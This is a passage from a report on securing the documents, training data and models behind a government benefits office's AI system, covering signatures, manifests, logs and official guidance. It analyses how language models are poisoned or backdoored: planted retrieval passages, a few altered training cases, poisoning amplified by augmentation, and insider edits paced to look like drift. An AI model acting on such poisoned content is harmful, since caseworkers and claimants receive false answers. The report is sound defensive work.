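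Avramov and colleagues' proof applies to the index the provider committed to, and they treat whether that index is well formed as a separate question. If the index contains a planted passage and the search returns it, the proof is still valid. Qiu and colleagues also don't prove that the system embedded the question properly, and they rely on other means, such as a public log, to choose the current snapshot. An agency that runs its own search and can let auditors rerun it gains little from these proofs.

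### From training records to weights

For fine-tuning, the office needs a manifest, a signed list of everything that went into the run. It should contain the hashes of the starting weights, the training code and every training record (or the root of the records' Merkle tree), along with the settings, the random seed that determines the order of the records, and the hash of the resulting weights.

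The software should check the data against the manifest immediately before training. Under the NSA guidance, an office whose database fails this check should abort the run and audit the whole database to find what changed. Removing only the record that failed, even to meet a deadline, is risky because whoever changed it may also have changed others and updated their hashes. Stopping the run also takes far less work than finding and repairing a bad model later.

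A signed manifest is only a statement by the person who ran the training. That person could list 40,000 clean cases, add 30 altered ones during the run, and sign the resulting weights. The hashes would all match, because they can verify that the listed records and the weights are unchanged, but not that those records alone produced the weights.

An auditor could repeat the training, but the rounding differences that affect embeddings also accumulate during training, so the final weights probably won't match exactly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists several alternatives, including replaying the run between saved checkpoints. Suppose the trainer saves 100 checkpoints and the auditor replays 10 of the 100 segments, chosen at random. If the 30 extra cases were scattered through the run, they would affect about 26 segments, and the auditor would have about a 96%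 chance of replaying at least one of them. If the trainer put all 30 into one segment, the chance would be 10%. Even when replaying an affected segment, the auditor has to tell the effect of a few extra cases from ordinary rounding.

The survey's other options also have drawbacks. Special hardware can run the training in a protected area and certify which program ran, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker. Several parties can run the same job and compare results, which works if at least one is honest and they remove the differences between their machines.

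Researchers have also begun to make zero-knowledge proofs of training itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that links four things:

- h₀ = H(θ₀), the hash of the starting weights
- Π, the training program, including its settings and rules for random choices
- c_D = Com(D), a commitment to the dataset D
- h_T = H(θ_T), the hash of the final weights

If the proof is valid, running the training procedure Π on the dataset D turned the starting weights into the final weights, and the trainer could not have added 30 cases from outside D. The method is mainly for LoRA and similar techniques. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also provides proofs of LoRA training, covering each step from the model's predictions to the change in the weights, for models with up to 13 billion weights.

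These proofs take a lot of time and memory because they must account for every intermediate number in the computation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 TB of memory in total, and fits on a single chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. They report that zkLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Taotao Wang is an author of both their paper and the zkLoRA paper. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* took 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, but the survey found no model size reported for it, so its times can't be compared with zkLoRA's.

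If each step covered two of the office's cases, one pass through 40,000 cases would take 20,000 steps. Proving them would take roughly four to eight weeks at zkLoRA's speed, or four to seven days at the faster one. A vendor might do this if a contract required it. An office that trains its own model could have a second official watch the run, which would be much cheaper. If the 30 altered cases were already in the committed dataset, the proof would only confirm that the model was trained on them.

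### Tools available in 2026

Signing finished model files is the most mature of these practices. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched a specification for it, OpenSSF Model Signing, in June 2025, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and other companies (OpenSSF, 2025). The signer creates a manifest listing each model file's path and hash, then signs the manifest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). According to OpenSSF, the tools work with models of any format and size and accept several kinds of key.

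NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Yet the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still labelled the software "Alpha", meaning an early version. By July 2026 the project had widened its aims to include datasets and AI agent workflows, as its lead, Mihai Maruseac of OpenAI, discussed in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS* (2026).

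A valid signature on a downloaded model shows that the office has the files the vendor released. If the model already had a backdoor when the vendor signed it, the signature is still valid. Once the office changes the weights by fine-tuning, the vendor's signature no longer applies, so the office has to sign the result itself.

A bill of materials covers more, but less rigorously. For ordinary software, it lists a program's components so that a buyer can check whether any has a known flaw. A version for AI can also list the models and datasets behind a system. The G7 (2026) published minimum elements for an AI version in May, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that following them is voluntary. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, expects revisions as the technology changes, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM)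 for artificial intelligence* (2026). The G7 document calls such a list "not sufficient" to secure a supply chain, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports.

If a contractor admits that one of its datasets was bad, an agency with complete bills of materials can quickly find every model that used it. But a supplier can leave a dataset out of a bill by mistake or on purpose, and the agency can't tell from the bill that anything is missing.

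Sharif argues in an Internet-Draft that the two main formats for these lists record a model's history without any cryptographic check. Anyone can submit such a proposal to the internet's main standards body, and this one is a single person's assessment. Both formats do have fields for hashes. The draft proposes a chain of signed statements from training data to each output, in which each statement refers to the one before. Nothing suggests that agencies use it yet.

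### A valid signature on a false rule

When every check succeeds, the office knows that it has exactly the bytes that were signed with a particular key. The signing time is less certain, because the signer's own computer usually supplies it. Suppose the office learns in April that a thief has had a policy officer's key since 3 March. It can reject everything signed with that key and dated 3 March or later, but the thief could have backdated a forged circular to 1 March. If an outside log first received the circular's hash on 20 March, the office has good reason to reject the circular.

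Hashes, signatures and provenance records don't show that the text is true or that the person who signed it acted in good faith. Suppose a policy officer changes the savings limit in the manual from $6,000 to $60,000 and signs the new version with her own key. The software hashes the page, adds an entry to the log and computes a new root. At the next indexing run, the parser produces a passage with the false limit, and the system signs that too. When a caseworker asks about the limit, the retrieved passage passes every check, and the model answers $60,000 with a citation to a verified source.

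Every step in the chain worked, but a caseworker who sees the word "verified" may trust the wrong figure more than before. An agency that displays such a label should explain that it refers to the origin of the text.

Patil's first tests measured this limit. With signature checks as the only defence, no attack by an outsider succeeded. Insiders with valid keys succeeded 8% of the time, or 11% if they also knew how the defence worked, and both rates were the same as with no defence. The tests used only 500 passages and simulated signatures, so the percentages mean little for a real agency. But signature checks by design don't reduce these insiders' success, because they accept a false edit signed with a valid key just as they accept a true one.

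Signatures do help after the event. Once the office identifies the false edit, it can list everything else that the officer's key signed and review it. Patil expresses the combined benefit as:

P(defence) = D + (1 − D) × P(forensic)

D is the chance that a content check stops the attack, and P(forensic) is the chance that investigators later identify who did it. The formula overstates protection because it counts tracing an attack afterwards as a successful defence. If D is 0 and investigators identify nine insiders in ten, the formula gives 90%, even though every attack reached the caseworkers.

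### Making a false edit harder to sign

An office can require two people with separate keys to sign a change, so that one dishonest officer or one stolen key is not enough to make it. The second signer may also catch an honest mistake, such as an extra zero. The requirement fails if the two officials work together, or if the second approves whatever the first sends. An administrator who can issue keys can also defeat it alone by inventing a second official.

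Two-person approval is too slow for the letters that arrive every day, but it suits documents that rarely change and affect many answers. The manual might change twenty times a month. If the second official spends fifteen minutes checking each change against the statute, the checks take five hours a month.

The office can also restrict each key to certain subjects. The officer for housing support could sign changes to the housing chapter but not to the savings limit, and the clerks who scan letters could sign only that a letter arrived. The system has to enforce these restrictions when it checks a signature, using a list that assigns keys to subjects. Anyone who can edit that list can bypass the restrictions, so changes to it should also require two signatures. Restricting keys reduces the number of people who can change the savings limit from perhaps fifty to three, but it doesn't stop those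 three from making an improper change.

The office could make later changes to its log detectable by sending each day's root hash to its inspector general or a national archive, which would need to store only 32 bytes and a date. The hash reveals practically nothing about the documents, so even an office with secret records could send it. If an insider later rewrote the March entries and recomputed the rest of the log, the new root hashes would not match the outside copies. Those copies would also make it hard for the office to show an auditor one version of the manual while its caseworkers used another.

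Sigstore, an open-source signing project, issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, ties it to the identity of a developer or program, and records the signing in a transparency log. According to the project's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log helps keep a rogue insider from releasing a model as though the company had signed it. This depends on someone reading the log. A daily message to each policy officer listing what her key had signed would quickly expose a stolen key. It wouldn't expose an officer who signed an improper change herself, since only she would receive the message.

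### Records that nobody signed

Most of an agency's documents were created before it had any system for signing them. If the agency signs a 1998 memo today, the signature can only reveal changes made from now on. If an insider altered the memo last year, the agency will be signing the altered version, and the signature won't reveal the alteration.

Older copies can show that a memo has stayed the same since an earlier date. If a backup tape from 2019 contains a file with the same hash as the current memo, nobody has changed the memo since 2019, assuming that nobody tampered with the tape. A printed original or a copy in another agency's archive can show the same about the text, though someone has to compare the words because the hashes won't match. These checks are worth doing for the few old memos that are the only source for a rule.

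Patil proposes giving each document a trust weight based on the evidence behind it. The weight can be at most 0.5 if the system only verified the web address the document came from, 0.6 if the office recorded a hash when it took the document in, 0.8 if several official sources support it, and 1.0 if it has a full signature. Unsigned legacy material with no such support gets 0.1. The search multiplies each passage's similarity to the query by the document's weight. Patil didn't test the intermediate levels.

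The weights could exclude the few relevant documents on a thinly covered topic. In the flood-relief example, the only two memos on the question scored about 0.8, and passages about other grants scored about 0.5. If the memos are unsigned and have a weight of 0.1, their scores fall to about 0.08. Fully trusted passages about other grants would then take all five places, and the rule would not reach the model. Showing the caseworker the memo with a warning that it is old and unsigned seems safer than hiding it.

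Patil also offers a formula for a partly signed collection. If a share p of the documents has valid signatures, an outsider's success rate should be at most:

(1 − p) × success rate without the defence

PoisonedRAG needed only five passages among millions, so signing 99% of documents seems unlikely to cut an attack's success rate from 97% to about 1%. If the system still accepts new unsigned documents, an attacker can add five passages however many other documents are signed, and could succeed as often as before. If it accepts none, an outsider can't add any, and the share of old documents without signatures hardly matters. The office should therefore set a cutoff date, take in its old records as a closed set, and require a signature on everything that arrives later. A clerk's signature on a letter from the public would show only that the office received it.

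A closed set can still contain false text that was planted before it was closed. Patil added false documents to the collection before switching on RAGShield, which compares new documents with existing ones. Attacks failed when 2% of the collection was poisoned, but succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% was poisoned and about 13% of the time when 20% was.

### Deleting from a log that keeps everything

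An append-only log is useful because nobody can remove an entry without detection, but agencies must sometimes remove records. Retention schedules require them to destroy certain records after a number of years, courts order them to seal files, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people have their personal data corrected and, in some cases, erased. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only signed database "where feasible" and says that an agency may need to delete older material, but it doesn't explain how to do both.

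The usual way to allow for deletion is to keep the documents outside the log and put only their hashes in it. When an office has to delete a letter, it destroys the letter and leaves the hash. The chain of entries and the Merkle tree still verify, because both need only the hash.

A bare hash can still reveal a short record. Suppose the log holds the hash of a line that gives an applicant's name and savings, and someone knows the name and the format. That person can hash the line with every whole-dollar amount from $0 to $100,000 and look for a match, which takes an ordinary laptop less than a second. To prevent this, the office can add a long random number to each record before hashing it and destroy the number along with the record, since no one can check guesses without the number.

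The rest of the log entry may be sensitive too. An entry showing that the fraud team added a document to a named person's file on 3 March still reveals a lot after the document is deleted. The office should use case numbers that mean nothing outside its own systems, and keep the table linking those numbers to people in a system that allows deletion.

The office also has to delete the letter from the index and the backups, along with any summaries of it. The passage records help because they show which passages came from which document. If the letter was used in training, the manifest shows which models learned from it and may need retraining. But once the letter is deleted, nobody can replay the original training run exactly, so the office loses part of its ability to check the model by complying with the law.

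Once a document is gone, a dishonest official can lie about what it said or claim that the law required its destruction. The log should contain a signed entry for each deletion, stating the legal authority for it and recording a second person's approval. If the insider who forged the savings circular tried to destroy it as an expired record, an auditor would at least find a dated entry with the names of the signer and the approver.

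Offices normally correct a record by adding the corrected version and keeping the old one in the log. This suits a manual, because an appeal may depend on what a rule was in March, but not a case file that wrongly records an applicant as convicted of fraud, if the law entitles her to have the statement removed. Even where the law lets an office keep the old version, the office should leave it out of the search index. Otherwise, a search could find the false statement, with a valid signature, and give it to the model.

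## What official guidance asks of agencies, and where the evidence disagrees

Several governments have published advice on protecting the data behind AI systems. Much of it recommends the hashes, signatures and access limits described so far. Little of it is binding, and some of it conflicts with the experimental evidence.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The most detailed advice on data is the joint guidance from the NSA and its partners in the US and abroad. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US civilian agencies, owners of national security systems, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

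The guidance lists ten practices. Three concern integrity directly: getting data from reliable sources and tracking its provenance, using hashes to detect changes to data in storage or transit, and having each person who revises data sign the revision. Four mainly protect secrecy: encrypting data, keeping it on certified storage devices, using privacy techniques such as masking names, and wiping drives before reuse. The other three serve both purposes: running AI on trusted infrastructure, classifying data and controlling access to it, and repeating risk assessments.

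The agencies call these "recommended practical steps", and the document doesn't require anyone to follow them. The practice on signatures covers data used in training, fine-tuning and other processes "that affect model parameters". If a model only retrieves a manual, the manual doesn't affect its parameters, so an office could follow this practice and still leave the manual unsigned. The practice on reliable sources is broader and covers data for operating a system as well as training it.

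For purchased models, the guidance suggests requiring the developer to certify that the training data contained no "known compromised data". A vendor could truthfully certify this without ever having checked for poisoned records.

### Advice for buyers and assessors

In March 2026 Australia's cyber agency, together with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a revised and expanded version of earlier Australian guidance on AI supply chains (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the full text hosted by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. Each organisation decides which measures to prioritise.

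The document is useful to buyers because it pairs each risk with a question for the vendor, such as how the vendor makes sure nobody has tampered with its training data. It also warns that a hash can't reveal changes made before the source published the data. For data risks, it says prevention is often more effective than detection, which fits the poor results of backdoor scanners on large models.

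NCSC-NZ says joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but this claim needs more support. The report it links to appears to be the May 2025 guidance, which states that malicious actors use poisoning but identifies no incident. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used their attacks on public datasets. The attacks are clearly feasible, but that doesn't show how often they happen.

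*SAFE-AI*, by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues at MITRE (2025), is written for the assessors who check government systems. It isn't an official government position. The paper divides a system into its environment, AI platform, model and data, and matches the threats to each with security controls that federal agencies already know. It also gives assessors interview questions and describes the risk that remains after each control. An assessor trained on ordinary software might check the server that holds the benefits office's index without asking who can edit the documents in it.

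### Four existing controls

The controls in SAFE-AI come from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Four of these controls cover most of the path from a document to an answer. NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. The last column of this table gives each control's status in a discussion draft that NIST (2026) released in January.

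| Control | Use in the benefits office | What it can't prevent | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Only the policy unit can edit the manual, and the indexing program can read folders but not write to them | A policy officer misusing access that the job requires | Adapted to AI |
| Information integrity (SI-7) | The system checks hashes of documents, passages and training snapshots | False text that was present when the office recorded the hash | Proposed |
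| Provenance (SR-4) | Records link each passage to its source file and each model to its training records | An accurate record of where a false document came from | Proposed |
| Non-repudiation (AU-10) | A signature links each edit to one person | A false edit signed with a valid key | Not listed |

To apply least privilege, the draft suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity and restricting it to specific datasets. For example, a nightly indexing program would no longer run under an administrator's account that can change everything.

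Non-repudiation means having evidence that prevents a person from credibly denying an action they took. Its absence from the lists may mean little, since NIST describes them as incomplete. But the draft assumes that an agency has already adopted the catalogue's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. That set includes neither AU-10 nor SR-4, so an agency could adopt all of it and still be unable to show who changed the savings limit or where a passage came from.

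The overlays are late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal 2026, and the January outline moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. As of its 20 October 2026 update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the newest document. That outline covers predictive AI and uses equipment maintenance and job applicant screening as examples. The overlay for generative AI, which would cover language models, comes later in a series that NIST plans to finish in 2027 if it has the resources.

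The project's new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order does not change existing documents or the range of technologies covered by federal law. Officials looking for current guidance will have to search under both names.

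### Which rules are binding

The federal standard FIPS 200 requires US civilian agencies to select security controls from SP 800-53, although they can adapt the selection to their own risks. The overlays will be optional, and NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions in them as they like.

Civilian agencies must also follow memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. One of these, M-25-21, requires agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI or request a waiver. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that the government's personnel office generally doesn't consider an output a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning.

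That interpretation concerns hiring, but a federal benefits office might reason the same way. If caseworkers checked the manual before refusing a claim, the office could argue that its system wasn't high-impact. But if someone had altered the manual, the caseworkers would be checking the model's answer against the same altered page, so even a review done independently of the model could miss the error.

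Another memo, from December 2025, covers purchases of language models and is meant to prevent ideological bias. Some of the information it lets agencies request, such as how developers trained a model and who modified it, would also help agencies trace the model's provenance. Agencies that build their own models need similar documentation. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* reports that the memo also tells agencies to avoid asking for sensitive technical data such as model weights. Backdoor scanners need those weights, so an agency that follows this advice will usually depend on the vendor to run the scan.

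National security agencies have separate rules, which changed in June 2026 when a presidential memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). One of the new memorandum's four pillars calls for AI systems to be reliable and protected from unauthorised interference, which describes the aim of data integrity but not how an agency should achieve it. The defence act for fiscal 2026 separately directs the Pentagon to set a security framework for the AI it buys (Mondaq, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*).

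### Why the law treats retrieval and fine-tuning differently

Under Executive Order 12333, US intelligence agencies may collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures the Attorney General has approved. In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance that applied these procedures to AI models for the first time.

Buying a commercial model doesn't count as collecting its training data if the agency can't access that data in its original form. But an agency that fine-tunes a model on covered information, such as information about US persons, must follow its rules on use, querying, retention and dissemination "where applicable". The rules on querying may apply to each prompt someone gives the tuned model.

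Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, has written about both methods. In 2025 Feldman argued in Just Security that RAG fits existing law, because the documents stay in a database where retention schedules, access controls and audit logs already apply. RAG still has to comply with the rules, but an agency can see how to comply. In 2026 Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy*, argued that the same rules make no sense for weights, using the Defense Department's procedures as an example:

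- Retention: the department may keep unevaluated information about US persons for at most five years. If one training document has to go, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because no reliable method removes a single document's influence without full retraining.
- Dissemination: staff may share such information only with people who need it. Applied to a model, this could require every user to have clearance for the entire training set. Nor can an agency share a smaller part of a model, as it can with a file.
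- Querying: analysts must justify searches and keep them narrow. A prompt to a tuned model doesn't search for stored records at all.

Feldman expects agencies to respond by avoiding fine-tuning and relying on vendors' models that they can't inspect. Feldman now describes RAG as a poor substitute in some cases, because it adds delay and may perform worse than a tuned model. Feldman proposes an exemption for models that agencies have tested for memorised records and fitted with output filters, followed by new rules that distinguish storing a document from learning from it.

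The phrase "where applicable" seems to leave agency lawyers some room to skip rules that don't fit. Feldman rejects this reading because the guidance says that agencies "must comply" and because a cautious agency lawyer would apply every rule, though the second reason is a prediction about lawyers.

Kressel and colleagues take a stricter view of model weights. They argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, an agency must assume the model now contains that information and protect the model accordingly, because someone may be able to extract it. NCSC-NZ also warns that attackers may recover training data from a model that no longer has access to the original data.

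The disagreement depends largely on whether tuned models can reproduce their training records. Feldman claims that a properly designed model can't reproduce them on demand. He accepts, however, that models sometimes memorise passages, especially repeated or unusual ones, and that no safeguard is perfect. The backdoor scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on poisoned models repeating their training examples. This reliance supports treating a tuned model as sensitive until tests show otherwise, though it doesn't show that every rule written for databases suits a model.

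Feldman's argument about retention is also weaker for fine-tuning than for building a model from scratch. An agency can fine-tune the original model again without the expired document, which often takes little computing time. But if a batch of records expired every month, the agency would have to retrain and retest the model each time, and the staff time spent on testing could outweigh the reduction in risk from following the deletion rule.

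Complying with these privacy rules doesn't protect a system from poisoning. RAG may be easier to defend legally, but planted passages can still change its answers. Feldman's exemption would judge a model by what its users see, so a model with a backdoor could qualify if nobody used the trigger during testing. A signed manifest of training records would help with both privacy and poisoning, since an agency can use it to trace expired records and false ones.

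The status of the interim guidance is uncertain. The intelligence director's office promised to review it every six months, but Feldman found no public revision. The June memorandum replaced "associated guidance", which may or may not include the interim guidance. Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it still apply either way, but agencies would have less help interpreting them if the interim guidance was replaced.

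### Outnumbering poisoned examples

To counter deliberate false information, the joint guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends adding clean training data so that it will "outnumber" the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. They limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but a few can be enough to create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues later found that making a fine-tuning set a hundred times larger barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

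The guidance suggests producing more data through augmentation, which creates small variations of existing records. This could make things worse, because an office that doesn't know which records are bad will create variations of those too. With 10 altered cases among 40,000, the attack has about an 8% chance of success according to the formula from Souly's experiments. If the office made ten versions of every case, it would have 100 altered cases among 400,000, and the estimate would rise to 86% even though the share of altered cases was the same. This assumes that ten variations work as well as ten separate examples, which the experiments didn't test.

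Clean data helps mainly when it contradicts the poisoned records. An office worried about a backdoor that favours one advice firm should therefore add correctly refused claims from that firm to its training data, rather than thousands of unrelated cases.

### Reading abrupt change as an attack

In the joint guidance, the NSA and its partners also explain how to distinguish poisoning from data drift, which happens when real inputs gradually diverge from the training data. They consider drift the more likely cause when performance changes slowly, and an attack more likely when it changes abruptly and dramatically. They cite no measurements for this rule.

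Their own examples of drift include abrupt and harmless changes, such as a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres or two organisations merging. Laws can also change overnight, as the US standard deduction did in July 2025. Suppose a benefits office sees 40 harmless abrupt changes a year, from new rules, software upgrades and replacement models, and suffers one attack every two years. If half of all attacks cause an abrupt change, the chance that any given abrupt change comes from an attack is:

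P(attack | abrupt change) = 0.25 / (40 + 0.25) ≈ 0.6%

The rule would be right only if attacks caused more abrupt changes than harmless events did. In an invented example where harmless events cause 40 abrupt changes a year and half of all attacks cause one, that would take more than 80 attacks a year.

Mistaking poisoning for drift is more dangerous than the reverse. Poisoning can leave standard test scores and answers to untargeted questions almost unchanged, so an office that tracks only overall accuracy might see no change, abrupt or gradual. An insider could also add three altered cases a month for ten months, so that any visible effect would build slowly and look like drift.

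The speed of a shift in answers is still worth recording, because an abrupt shift gives investigators a date to start from. Checking whether an authorised change explains the shift is more useful. If answers about savings shift and the log shows no new rule, software or model at that time, someone should investigate, however small the shift.

### Validating again whenever data change

According to the NSA guidance, verification and validation are necessary "each time new data or user feedback is introduced into the model". An office that fine-tunes once a month can do this before it releases each new version. A retrieval index, however, may change every night. Adding a document to it can change the answers as much as fine-tuning can, but the weights stay the same, and the guidance doesn't specify whether this counts as introducing data into the model.

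Choosing the test questions is harder than finding the computing time to run them. At half a second per answer, asking 500 questions three times each takes about 13 minutes. But a planted passage may change the answer to only one question. If caseworkers ask about 5,000 different things and the attacker picks one at random, a test set that covers 500 of them has a 10% chance of including it. The chance would be lower still if the attacker avoided common questions.

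The office could get better coverage by repeating the searches for the past year's real questions each night and comparing the results with the previous night's. The model would answer again only where the retrieved passages had changed, and staff would review only answers whose meaning or figures had changed. This would catch a forged circular that affected a question someone had already asked, but miss a planted passage about a new question. It would also flag every genuine rule change.

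NIST's January draft sets a looser schedule for a related check, vulnerability scanning. It calls for a scan at deployment, after "significant" changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. The draft also warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The number of new documents in an index is a poor measure of significance, because one changed figure in the manual may matter more than 1,000 routine letters. An office could run its full tests whenever a manual, statute or circular changes, and use the nightly comparison for everything else.

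### What an accrediting official could ask to see

Before a US government system goes into use, a senior official has to authorise it and accept the remaining risk. For a system that depends on agency documents, the official could ask for evidence behind each of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence to request | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved people and programs can change the data | A list of everyone who can write to the source folders, index and training set, with a failed test edit from an account outside the list | Someone on the list can make a false change |
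| The index matches the approved documents | A signed hash of the current index, and 50 passages that an auditor has rebuilt from their source files | The approved documents may be false or out of date |
| Planted passages rarely change answers | Tests on a copy of the agency's own collection, including rarely documented topics and one altered figure in a genuine manual | An attacker may use a method that the tests didn't cover |
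| The office trained the model only on the listed records | A signed manifest and a second official's record of the training run | The listed records may include altered ones |
| The tuned model has no backdoor | Matched test cases, a comparison with the untuned model and, if the weights are available, results from two kinds of scanner | The trigger may be something that nobody tested |
| The vendor's model is sound | Signed files, a bill of materials and a description of how the vendor searched for poisoned data | The vendor may have missed or omitted something |
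| The office can recover from a bad record | A timed exercise that starts with one marked record and ends with a repaired system and a list of affected answers | Recovery can't begin until someone notices the problem |
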